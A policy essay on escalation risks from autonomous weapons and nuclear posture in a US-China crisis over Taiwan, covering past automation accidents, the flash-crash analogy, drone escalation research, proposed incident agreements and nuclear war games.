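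A captain can interpret an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, uses that example to explain what leaders lose by delegating to software, which follows its program even after the program has stopped making sense. The paper predates language models that are good at interpreting instructions, and a current model could probably explain the order. But models have changed their advice when researchers altered a deadline or a country's name, so a model that understands an order won't necessarily exercise sound judgement about it.

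### Errors by crews and by software

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew thought a fighter was diving towards them. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but under stress the crew misread or misreported the data. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

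He also had a recent reason to fear waiting. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles in the same waters. The *Stark* never fired back, and 37 sailors died. The US Navy then stressed to its captains that they did not have to be hit before they could fire. This rule was meant to prevent another attack like the one on the *Stark*, but it made a mistake like that of the *Vincennes* more likely. A stricter rule would have reduced that risk but left ships more exposed to attack.

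Software was also at fault during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both of its crew, and an American F/A-18 in April, killing the pilot. The system classified the returning Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the soldiers accepted the classification. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust it.

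The board also pointed out that friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that war, while the Patriots faced nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. A larger share of alarms would be false in a crisis over Taiwan before any fighting, when airliners and military aircraft would make thousands of flights and there might be no attack to detect. Automatic modes are therefore least trustworthy while leaders are still trying to avoid a war. They are most useful once many missiles are arriving, and the Patriots intercepted Iraqi missiles that left their crews almost no time to react.

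Having a human decision-maker present was not enough to prevent these accidents. One was aboard the *Vincennes*, where the screens showed correct data, and others were beside the Patriot launchers.

### What is in service around Taiwan

At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed large uncrewed submarines, uncrewed surface vessels and jet drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. Weapons shown in a parade may be years from regular service, but the PLA's procurement requests also show interest in such systems.

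Taiwan announced plans in July 2025 to buy nearly 50,000 drones by 2027, most of them small. It also makes the Chien Hsiang, which attacks radars much as the Harpy does. The American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Paparo, said in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded, to gain time for other forces to arrive. The Pentagon's Replicator programme was supposed to supply thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then.

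These numbers are a better guide to how many machines each side wants than to how independently the machines will operate, because the same drone can switch between control by a pilot and control by software. Shugart expects autonomy to spread because both militaries would try to cut each other's communications in a war, and a drone that needs a link would be useless without it. He also expects fewer objections to autonomy at sea and in the air than on land, because the targets are mostly ships and aircraft rather than individual people, though those ships and aircraft would often have people aboard.

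### The flash crash

Two automated systems could each work as designed and still produce something that neither owner wanted. Scharre has called the extreme case a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares briefly stood nearly 1,000 points down, about 9 per cent, and recovered much of the loss within half an hour. The two American market regulators reconstructed what had happened:

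1. An investment fund began selling 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold at 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. Programs belonging to high-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and began selling them to one another, which raised the volume.
3. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.
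4. As prices fell, other firms' programs stopped trading, and buyers became scarce. In one 14-second period, the fast firms traded more than 27,000 contracts among themselves and others but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
5. The exchange's computers stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover.

This could happen without any of these programs malfunctioning. Some experts think the regulators put too much weight on the fund's order. A British trader later pleaded guilty to charges that included placing fake orders that day to mislead other traders, and a military would also have reasons to deceive an opponent's software.

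A similar sequence could occur between Chinese drones and an American uncrewed vessel east of Taiwan. The times and rules in this table are invented.

| Seconds | What happens | Rule in the software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A Chinese drone points its radar at the American vessel | Identify any vessel within 3 kilometres |
| 2 | The vessel jams the radar | Jam any radar that tracks this vessel |
| 4 | The jamming also cuts the drone's link, and the drone turns towards the source | Locate any source of jamming |
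| 10 | Two more drones approach | Assist a drone that has lost contact |
| 35 | The vessel shoots down the nearest drone | Fire on aircraft that come within 1 kilometre during jamming |
| 36 | Nearby units on both sides list new hostile targets | Share every hostile contact |
| 90 | The first alert reaches an officer at each headquarters | – |

Each of these rules is easy to defend on its own, but the combination causes trouble, and nobody could have tested it because each side keeps its rules secret. When the alerts arrive, the American officer will see that a Chinese radar tracked the vessel first, while the Chinese officer will see that the Americans were the first to jam and the first to fire.

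The comparison with the market works well up to the thirty-sixth second, but less well after that. An exchange can stop trading because every trader has accepted its authority, and no such authority exists at sea to impose a pause. Deaths also cannot be reversed, whereas the exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices. Finally, firms had a good reason to switch off a program that was losing money, but a commander under attack may want to keep the software running.

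Other differences favour the military. Weapons run out, and they take time to reach their targets. Trading orders cross a market in thousandths of a second, but a missile flying at 300 metres a second needs more than five minutes to reach a target 100 kilometres away, and an uncrewed vessel doing 30 knots needs nearly two hours. These delays would slow the spread of a clash and might give someone time to stop a second salvo, although the first usually could not be recalled.

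A skirmish between machines could be over before anyone knew about it, but a war that grew at the same speed is harder to imagine, because governments would have to let missile units fire automatically on targets reported by other machines. Militaries could take a fairly easy precaution by letting their machines share hostile contacts but requiring an officer to approve any attack based on another unit's report.

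In a war game described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., RAND Corporation, 2020), China, the United States and US allies had widespread AI and autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of a wish to de-escalate. But this was one game, and human players imagined how the machines would behave, so it illustrates one way escalation could happen but can't be used to estimate how often it would.

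### Losing a machine instead of a crew

The best evidence on the other side is how governments respond when their drones are destroyed. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Moscow publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether the missing crew explains this difference. He asked groups of national-security professionals to plan a response to an opponent shooting down an American military aircraft. Some groups, chosen at random, read that the aircraft was a drone, and the others read that it had people on board, but the scenario was otherwise the same. He expected the loss of a drone to create less need to weaken the opponent or protect America's reputation, and to provoke less anger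 and desire for revenge. The games and a survey experiment on military officers supported his theory that drones can limit escalation. *The Remote Revolution*, an account by Boston University's Pardee School of a talk he gave there, reports that no team proposed strikes in retaliation for a drone, while every team retaliated for a crewed aircraft.

The loss of a real drone in June 2019 came much closer to causing a clash than the games would suggest. After Iran shot down the $130 million American aircraft, President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. But by his own account, he had strikes on Iran ready and called them off with about ten minutes to go, after hearing how many people they might kill. The lack of American casualties made it easier to stop.

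In those cases, the harm was to a machine. If a drone kills a sailor, whether by firing or by accident, the other government has to respond to a death, and the drone's lack of a crew does not help. An uncrewed vessel can also have people aboard, as the case of the missing repairman showed. The war games also tested Americans' reactions, and Chinese leaders may care less about the cost of a lost drone than about where it was shot down.

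Drones could also cause more incidents by making each one seem less risky. Lin-Greenberg calls this a moral hazard. In *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025), he says drones create "new rungs on the escalation ladder", because leaders use them in disputes where they would not risk a pilot. If losing a drone is a tenth as likely to bring retaliation as losing a crewed aircraft, drones make a crisis safer only if they are lost less than ten times as often. Lin-Greenberg leaves open what will change as drones become more autonomous.

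The Chinese drone that entered Taiwan's airspace in January 2026 fits both halves of his argument. It spent a few minutes over Pratas, a remote island that Taiwan holds in the South China Sea, flying too high for the anti-aircraft weapons there to reach, and left after Taiwan broadcast warnings. Under the policy Chiu announced in 2022, Taiwan could have called this a first strike. It protested instead, and the incident did not escalate. But Beijing had taken a new step that would have been much riskier with a pilot on board, and repeated flights could make it as routine as crossing the median line. Sacks recommends that Taiwan also use cheap uncrewed systems to watch Chinese forces, instead of wearing out its fighters and frigates. That would put fewer people at risk, but it would also bring uncrewed systems from the two sides into contact more often.

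### What it costs to keep machines in check

The simplest remedy is to keep autonomous systems out of the most dangerous places. A government can do this alone by programming its vessels not to approach another country's coast or a busy air route, and the other side can see whether they stay away. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that governments could also agree on areas that are off-limits to autonomous systems. They add that such areas are hardest to agree on where they would be most useful, because staying out of disputed waters can look like giving up a claim to them. An agreed zone near Taiwan would also put the island's defenders at a disadvantage, because it would restrict their drones while Chinese missiles could still reach the island from the mainland.

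Leaders also need a way to recall autonomous weapons, but they cannot order a weapon to stop if it has no communications link, even after they have agreed to a ceasefire. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in 1815 because word of a peace treaty had not reached them. One remedy is to make permission to attack expire. If a vessel's permission lapsed after two hours unless headquarters renewed it, no vessel could go on fighting for more than two hours after losing contact. But an opponent who knew this could disarm the whole fleet by jamming its communications for two hours. An expiry time therefore works well in a standoff, when an idle vessel does little harm, but is a poor rule during an invasion.

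In a large attack, an officer does not have time to approve every shot. Suppose China fires 40 missiles with a flight time of seven minutes, and a Taiwanese battery has three minutes left after detecting and assessing them. An officer who takes ten seconds over each missile can approve only 18 interceptions. The officer could instead approve a whole class of targets for a short time, such as anything on a ballistic path towards one air base in the next ten minutes. A person would still be responsible for starting the defence, and aircraft would be excluded from it. But this depends on the software distinguishing aircraft from missiles, which the Patriots failed to do in 2003.

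Approval rules can reasonably be stricter for weapons that strike ships and crewed aircraft than for those that only intercept missiles, because delay does less harm in attack than in defence. An uncrewed vessel may miss a chance to attack a ship while it waits for permission, but the same delay at a missile-defence battery could mean losing the air base it protects.

Horowitz and Scharre suggest using paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts to show other crews how autonomous a craft is. A captain who knew that software was steering a nearby vessel might not mistake a sudden turn for a threat. However, the owner can change the software without changing the marking, and the marking is useful only if people trust and understand it. Even operators have sometimes misunderstood which mode their own system was in. An opponent might also use the markings to choose vessels to ram or seize, expecting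 no retaliation for an attack on a machine.

Shugart therefore advises governments to make rules about behaviour that the other side can see. The table gives examples from his lists.

| Another crew can usually check | Another crew cannot readily check |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and height | Whether a person or software is in control |
| Markings, lights and radio broadcasts | What would make the craft open fire |
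| Some of the weapons on board | How many other craft are nearby |
| Conduct in everyday encounters | How the owner would react to losing it |

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz and Scharre propose an international autonomous incidents agreement that combines several of these ideas, modelled on the rules that the American and Soviet navies adopted in 1972. It would set out how autonomous craft should behave near other countries' forces. Governments could also use it to share information about deployments in disputed areas and to consult when something goes wrong, possibly over a hotline. Other crews could judge a craft by what it did, so inspectors would not need to read anyone's code.

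Under a "shoot second" rule, an autonomous craft fires only if fired at. If both sides followed it, two patrols of machines could meet without either starting a fight. In the hypothetical clash, the rule would have let the American vessel jam the drones but not shoot one down. A vessel following the rule could not stop a cutter from ramming it or a tug from towing it away, so its owner would have to accept losing some vessels. Shugart warns that an opponent may provoke a craft to learn how it reacts, and a craft with a published rule would be easy to test.

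Such an agreement has attracted some interest in China. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that covered military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. But China tends to want trust before it accepts verification, while Western governments more often see verification as a way to build trust. Earlier naval rules also have a mixed record. Collisions and near-collisions between American and Soviet ships became rarer and less serious after 1972 but did not stop. In the First World War, submarines could not follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships without exposing themselves to attack, and governments abandoned the rules.

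Shugart proposes that Washington and its allies first declare how their own uncrewed craft will behave. The United States and China would then amend their existing encounter rules, and only later negotiate broader terms, such as shared radio frequencies and a promise not to blind each other's navigation sensors. Either side could suspend most of the terms at any time, which makes them easier to agree to but less reliable when they are needed. He accepts that both sides might set them aside in a full-blown crisis, and expects them to help mainly by preventing the incident that would start one.

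Experts have done little work on this. Founders Pledge, a charity, gave CNAS $100,000 to study the idea. Its *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a one-day workshop of officials, AI companies and scholars. One participant thought the group had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than anyone had in all previous years. A later article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, still presents the agreement as something governments could try.

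### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi came closest to addressing control of autonomous weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The American account comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. According to AsiaOne, he said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He later said, more narrowly, that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

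These promises differ in scope. The first covers every military decision, including whether a battery intercepts a missile, while the last covers only the start of something large. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". An officer who switched a Patriot battery to automatic an hour before it fired was, in a sense, involved. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each shot.

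The Chinese account is weaker. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and make sure AI always remains under human control. It does not mention weapons or military decisions. It also does not describe the point as agreed, although it says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. Beijing may have accepted what Bessent described but preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a commitment.

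Neither government described any means of carrying out the understanding, such as a text, a list of weapons or a way to check compliance. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) made the same point nine days after the meeting. If the new AI communication channel covers military systems at all, officials could use it to ask what "involved" means.

The understanding still has some value. An American or Chinese officer who objects to an automatic mode can now cite a president, and each government would suffer politically if it openly handed a large operation to software. But neither was likely to do that over Taiwan. Bessent's narrower wording does not cover a single shot from an uncrewed vessel, which might start a battle, and a ban on every automatic response would leave ships and air bases unable to defend themselves against a large salvo. A more useful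 promise would be that uncrewed craft near Taiwan will not fire first on a crewed ship or aircraft. Neither navy could inspect the other's software to confirm this, so each would have to rely on how the other's craft had behaved in earlier encounters.

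## Keeping a conventional crisis from turning nuclear

A war that began with a shot from an uncrewed vessel would probably be fought at first with conventional missiles, aircraft and submarines, and both governments would want to keep it that way. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. The United States has about 3,700, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The war could still turn nuclear if one side attacked something that also served the other's nuclear forces, if a losing side gambled on using nuclear weapons, or if a warning system gave a false alarm.

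### Conventional targets with nuclear uses

Nuclear and conventional forces often share bases, sensors or command links, so an attack on one may hit the other. Specialists call this entanglement. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), the physicist James Acton focused on warning and command systems. A country that loses some of these systems in a conventional war may think a nuclear attack is about to follow. It may also fear losing its nuclear forces, or its ability to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and act while it still can.

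| Target | Reason to attack it in a conventional war | What else the attack might destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for China's DF-26 missile | They threaten Guam and American ships | Launchers with a nuclear mission |
| Chinese submarines near their bases | Some of them hunt American ships | Submarines that carry nuclear missiles |
| Chinese command links | They direct the air and missile war | The means of sending nuclear orders |
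| American early-warning satellites | They help to intercept conventional missiles | Warning of a nuclear attack |
| American bombers | They carry conventional bombs and missiles | Part of the American nuclear force |

In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon said that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on its warning and command systems. A Chinese officer who blinded a satellite to get missiles past Guam's defences could therefore cross an American nuclear threshold without meaning to.

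Caitlin Talmadge, the political scientist who doubts that new technology drives escalation, tested Posen's Cold War argument on China in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017). She concluded that Beijing could reasonably fear that an American conventional campaign was meant to disarm it, and might then see a limited nuclear strike as its least bad option, despite its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

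Suppose that, five days into the fighting, American aircraft bomb a rail junction to keep conventional missiles from reaching launchers near the coast. China keeps most of its warheads in a central store in the Qinling mountains and in regional stores, and according to Kristensen and colleagues, units at each missile base would move them by rail and road. Chinese officers would have to judge whether the target was the conventional missiles or the nuclear warheads. The American pilots might not know that warheads travelled on that line.

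Some of this danger has shrunk since Talmadge wrote. The Pentagon put China's stockpile of nuclear warheads in the low 200s in 2020 and the low 600s by 2024, and a larger force is harder to destroy. China has also built 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in its northern deserts, beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. But more warheads do not protect the command links needed to use them, and the DF-26 can still carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. China has roughly 100 nuclear warheads for its regional missiles. Most of those missiles have no nuclear mission, but an American pilot could not tell from the air which launchers do.

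### What the no-first-use pledge covers

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". The United States has never made such a promise. But in its 2024 report on the PLA, which Kristensen and colleagues quote, the Pentagon judged that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat in Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's rule. Chinese officials have also said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons.

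The private exception makes entanglement more dangerous, because Americans cannot know how Beijing would apply it to a DF-26 brigade. Still, Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that Beijing has departed from the pledge, and think its threshold for nuclear use is probably high. China has spent heavily on conventional forces, which suggests it hopes to win without nuclear weapons.

The best-known study of Chinese thinking on nuclear escalation is *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), for which Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel read Chinese military sources and interviewed Chinese experts. The experts doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had started, so they expected leaders on both sides to avoid even limited nuclear use and were confident that a war with the United States would stay conventional. American strategists worried more about stumbling into nuclear use but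 were more hopeful of keeping it limited. Cunningham and Fravel thought this combination was dangerous because Chinese commanders might push a conventional war too far, not expecting it to turn nuclear, and Americans might use a small nuclear weapon, believing China would answer with another small one.

The Department of War now describes Chinese thinking differently. It thinks the PLA is probably developing nuclear weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, less powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, and has long wanted to be able to carry out limited nuclear counterstrikes and control escalation. It also thinks Beijing increasingly hopes its nuclear forces will keep other countries out of a conventional war. Both accounts could be accurate if Chinese thinking has changed, or if the officers who plan for nuclear war disagree with the experts whom Cunningham and Fravel interviewed.

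But the public version of the Pentagon's report gives little evidence about motives, and American agencies have misjudged Chinese forces before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, which is more than it has even now. Cunningham and Fravel's interviews are better evidence of what Chinese experts believed in the 2010s. The new weapons are a better guide to the options Xi may have in the 2030s, but neither source can show which he would choose if an invasion were failing.

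### Early warning counterstrike

China's traditional plan was to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards. It is now working towards what Chinese writers call early warning counterstrike, in which its missiles leave the ground before the incoming warheads explode. The Department of War sets out the evidence in its December 2025 report, the latest edition:

- **Satellites.** China probably launched two more infrared warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025, which Kristensen and colleagues say brings the likely total to five.
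- **Radars.** Several large ground stations can detect missiles thousands of kilometres away.
- **Silos.** The PLA has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with solid-fuelled missiles, which crews can fire quickly.
- **Training.** In December 2024 the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as it would have to do in a counterstrike.

In a training exercise in November 2021, umpires told a Chinese missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The standard procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the battalion to launch on the spot. Chinese accounts did not disclose whether the unit's missiles were nuclear.

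The claim that missiles have been loaded into the silos is the most disputed. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and saw no widespread loading, though crews could have loaded missiles when no satellite was overhead. American intelligence had reported that some silo lids did not open properly because of corruption. In spring 2024, covers appeared over more than 30 silos in one field, probably so that workers could repair or replace the lids. The Pentagon may well be right that missiles have been loaded, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

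| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime readiness | Land-based missiles can leave within minutes of an order | Nearly all warheads are probably stored apart from their launchers |
| Launching before impact | An option presidents have had for decades | A capability the PLA is still developing |
| Using nuclear weapons first | Not ruled out | Ruled out in public |

American policy has moved slightly the other way. In 2013 President Barack Obama told the Pentagon to keep the ability to launch under attack but to look for ways to rely on it less, on the grounds that a surprise attack had become very unlikely.

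Early warning counterstrike is also in tension with China's no-first-use pledge. In a report to a treaty conference in April 2026, Beijing said it would strike back if it "suffers a nuclear attack", but a country that launches on warning has not suffered one yet. Few people would quarrel over a difference of minutes if the warning were right, but if it were wrong, China would have used nuclear weapons first.

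### Whether a faster launch makes China safer

The case for the new posture is that an attacker gains nothing by destroying empty silos. A Chinese leader who knows that the missiles will launch before they are hit has less reason to use them early in a war, and an American president has less reason to attack them. Washington and Moscow have long made this argument about their own missiles. Kristensen and colleagues think it reasonable to expect Beijing to want the same protection. They add that the silos and satellites could equally be meant to disperse and launch missiles quickly in a crisis, without necessarily launching on warning. Fravel, Hiim and Trøan likewise saw no proof in 2023 of a formal shift to a more aggressive posture.

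The case against is that leaders would have only minutes to decide. Chinese leaders would have about ten minutes to respond to missiles from the American mainland, by the rough estimate given earlier, and none against a submarine firing from nearby. The order has to come from the Central Military Commission, which at last count had two members. China's warning system is new, as was the Soviet one that mistook sunlight for missiles in 1983. Chinese officers may also keep doubts about the equipment to themselves. In March 2024 He Weidong, then a vice-chairman of the commission, complained that the PLA was getting poor equipment and that commission leaders were getting false reports. Beijing reportedly detained him a year later.

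How much China gains by launching early depends on what would survive if it waited. Suppose it has 100 missiles in silos and 30 on submarines and mobile launchers that no enemy can find. Each missile carries one warhead, and a surprise attack would destroy 90 of the missiles in silos. The table shows how many warheads would reach their targets; all the figures are invented.

| | No missile defence | A defence that stops 30 warheads |
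|---|---|---|
| China waits and retaliates afterwards | 40 | 10 |
| China launches on warning | 130 | 100 |

Without US missile defence, China gains little deterrence by launching on warning instead of waiting out an attack. Launching on warning could cause 130 nuclear explosions in American cities rather than 40, but no president would accept 40 any more readily than 130. With a good US defence, waiting would leave China able to cause only 10, and its leaders may doubt that this is enough to deter an attack. In May 2026 China and Russia called Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence, "a clear threat to strategic stability" (Wang, *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses 'clear threat' to stability*). Chinese planners have to prepare for the possibility that Golden Dome will work, and launching early is one way to do so.

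The silos would give China some protection even if it never launched on warning. If American planners did not know which 100 of the 320 silos held missiles, they would have to attack them all. At two warheads per silo, destroying those 100 missiles would take 640 warheads, about a sixth of the American stockpile. China can also hide its mobile missiles in tunnels across large mountain ranges, and Kristensen and colleagues consider it impossible to prevent China from retaliating with at least some of them.

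The argument that early launch strengthens deterrence is therefore weaker for China than it first appears, at least until missile defences improve a great deal, while the risk of a mistaken launch exists from the start. Even with the option to launch early, Xi could wait for nuclear explosions, as Podvig believes Moscow's procedure required. But officers who have trained for years to launch within minutes would be advising him not to wait.

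### Nuclear war games over Taiwan

No two nuclear powers have fought a war of this size, so researchers use war games to study when leaders might use nuclear weapons. CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran one 15 times and published the results in *Confronting Armageddon* (2024), by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham. In the game, China invaded Taiwan and both sides could use nuclear weapons. The pressure to use them was greatest when the invasion was failing and the Chinese team feared that defeat would bring down the Communist Party. The researchers advised Washington to prepare to win the conventional war but offer Beijing a face-saving way out, because total victory was unachievable.

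The Heritage Foundation's October 2025 exercise, Azure Dragon, had the opposite outcome. Heritage first used language models to produce hypotheses, then brought in 15 people with backgrounds in policy, politics and defence to play the two sides, and planned to have the models replay the game thousands of times. In the scenario Keay and Peters describe, the war was three weeks old when play began. China had 20,000 troops ashore near Taichung and had already renounced its no-first-use pledge, and American forces were on their second-highest alert.

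1. China raised its force on the island to 60,000. The United States moved nuclear bombs and aircraft to South Korea and Japan but limited its conventional strikes to targets connected with the invasion.
2. China threatened Guam and warned American allies that hosting nuclear aircraft made them legitimate nuclear targets. The United States landed marines and sent nuclear-capable bombers to Australia.
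3. Chinese troops broke out of their beachhead, and China hit the bombers in Australia with a conventional weapon. American forces sank or disabled most of the Chinese navy but could not dislodge the army.
4. Nearly out of precision weapons and jet fuel, the American team used nuclear bombs and cruise missiles on Chinese air bases, some of them on the mainland.

The American team used nuclear weapons to replace conventional ones it had run out of, not because its government was about to fall. Keay and Peters suggest that running out of conventional weapons in this way may be a nuclear threshold of its own. The Chinese team never seriously considered using nuclear weapons first, because it was winning. CSIS's Chinese teams felt pressure to use them when they were losing. Together, the games suggest that the greater risk of first use comes from whichever side is losing the conventional war.

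Azure Dragon also contains some evidence about entanglement. American strikes had hit missile systems with both conventional and nuclear roles before play began, and China later attacked American nuclear bombers, but neither attack brought an immediate nuclear response. This is only mildly reassuring, because the game removes much of the confusion that makes entanglement dangerous. Players know what the other side's pieces are and that no real lives are at stake.

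Keay and Peters report that nuclear escalation "could be contained" below a large-scale exchange, but their own account gives reason to doubt this. The game ended just after the American strike. The Chinese players said they would certainly have retaliated and would have considered nuclear strikes on air bases in the continental United States, and the researchers write that continuing would have led to a large-scale exchange. In three-quarters of the survey answers, players agreed that careful targeting could keep small nuclear weapons within the region. This matches the American optimism that Cunningham and Fravel described, but the game ended too soon to test it.

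Some American players concluded that they should have used nuclear weapons on the beachhead in the first turn, the move the Chinese team had feared most. The exercise cannot show how China would have responded. It was a single run designed to find gaps in American capabilities, and the players predictably asked for more regional nuclear weapons and larger stocks of conventional ones. The findings better support the request for conventional weapons, since the American team turned to nuclear weapons only when conventional ones ran low. Keay and Peters call their results "directional". Replaying the game thousands of times with a language model would not remove the assumptions built into the game's opening position.

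### Limits leaders can set

Leaders can rule out some targets without giving up much military advantage. The United States does not need to attack China's desert missile silos to defend Taiwan, and China would not have to destroy American early-warning satellites to invade it, though it might be tempted to. Each government could keep its satellites well away from the other's early-warning satellites and track the other's satellites to check that they do the same. The Department of War reports that one Chinese satellite has repeatedly approached other countries' spacecraft in the high orbit that early-warning satellites use.

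The DF-26 is a much harder case. If American forces left its launchers alone, China could fire conventional missiles at Guam without fear of losing the launchers. A compromise might be to attack launchers that have fired or are preparing to fire at American forces, but spare warhead stores and the units that guard them. Beijing could help by basing its nuclear DF-26s separately, but it may prefer to keep Americans unsure which launchers are nuclear, because the doubt protects the conventional ones too.

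Announcing these limits gives the other side something to check. An American president could say on the first day of fighting that American forces were not attacking China's nuclear forces, and Chinese officers could compare that statement with what American bombs hit. A single mistake would make the promise less credible, so commanders would have to admit it quickly. Restraint can also look like weakness. In Azure Dragon, the American team worried about respecting Chinese red lines, and a player on the Chinese side wrote afterwards of being "shocked at how weak and indecisive" the American team was. Stares and Sacks expect such limits to collapse early, but even one that lasted three days would cover the period when both governments knew least about what was happening.

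Keeping nuclear alerts low is good advice, but it is harder for China to follow than for the United States. Chinese forces would go through as many as six stages, from everyday readiness through three levels of preparation to a preparatory order and then a formal order to launch. Because most Chinese warheads are in storage in peacetime, an early sign of rising alert could be trucks and trains carrying them to the launchers. Beijing says that it raises the alert to deter. Americans watching the convoys might see preparation for an attack, while Chinese leaders would fear that waiting too long would leave the warheads stuck in storage. American warheads that are already on missiles do not have to be moved, so Washington can more easily avoid visible nuclear preparations in a crisis. It could lose this advantage, though, by flying nuclear bombs to Korea and Japan, as the Azure Dragon players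 did.

Both governments would give up very little by notifying other countries of missile launches in advance. In September 2024 China fired an unarmed intercontinental missile from Hainan about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such launch since 1980. It told the United States, France, Britain, Australia and New Zealand beforehand, but not Japan or the Philippines. On 6 July 2026 it fired another missile into the Pacific from a submarine. Taiwan said its radar had tracked a missile, probably this one.

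The Department of War believes the PLA regards launching unarmed missiles as a way to deter an enemy during a crisis or a war. An unarmed missile launched from Hainan during a Taiwan war would look much like an armed one for some minutes. Beijing has an agreement with Moscow to give notice of some launches, so it does not object to this in principle, but it has refused to make a regular arrangement with Washington.

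Talks on reducing nuclear risk have mostly been short-lived. American and Chinese officials held a first round of arms control consultations in November 2023, and Beijing broke them off in 2024. The Pentagon dates the break to April, while *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) dates it to July and says that Beijing cited American arms sales to Taiwan. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. A State Department official said in April that Washington had sent Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, but diplomats could not confirm to Davenport that Washington had delivered any in writing.

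In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that they set no date for the dialogue and made no arms control commitments. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) dismisses the sentence about nuclear war as a vow recycled from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and points out that the leaders did not mention Taiwan. Those criticisms are fair, but the promise of a dialogue matters more than the vow. Beijing has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. A regular system for notifying each other of missile launches would be a sensible first item,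 since it limits nobody's weapons.

### The 2024 statement on human control

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They published no definition of human control and no way to verify it. Neither country was known to be planning to let a computer launch its missiles, so the affirmation did not require either to change any known plans. But according to the Pentagon, it was the one exception to Beijing's refusal to discuss reducing nuclear risks.

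Trump and Xi came close to repeating the promise of human control over nuclear weapons in Shenzhen, since a nuclear strike would plainly be one of the major military operations that Bessent said must involve a human. But he did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks that AsiaOne carried. Croucher's summary of the three-way declaration the same day covers the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but not human control. The two governments have endorsed a broader, vaguer commitment without publicly restating the nuclear promise, which they could do in one sentence when Trump and Xi meet in Miami.

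A fuller version of the Lima commitment to human control over nuclear use would also have to cover the warning that the human receives. If software reported an American attack and Xi approved a counterstrike four minutes later, a human would have made the decision, as the commitment requires, even if the report was wrong. The two governments could add that no leader will order a launch based on an automated assessment until officers have confirmed it with a separate sensor. Neither could verify the other's compliance. A missile from a nearby submarine might also arrive before officers could confirm the attack, so keeping the promise would sometimes mean waiting until the first explosion to respond.
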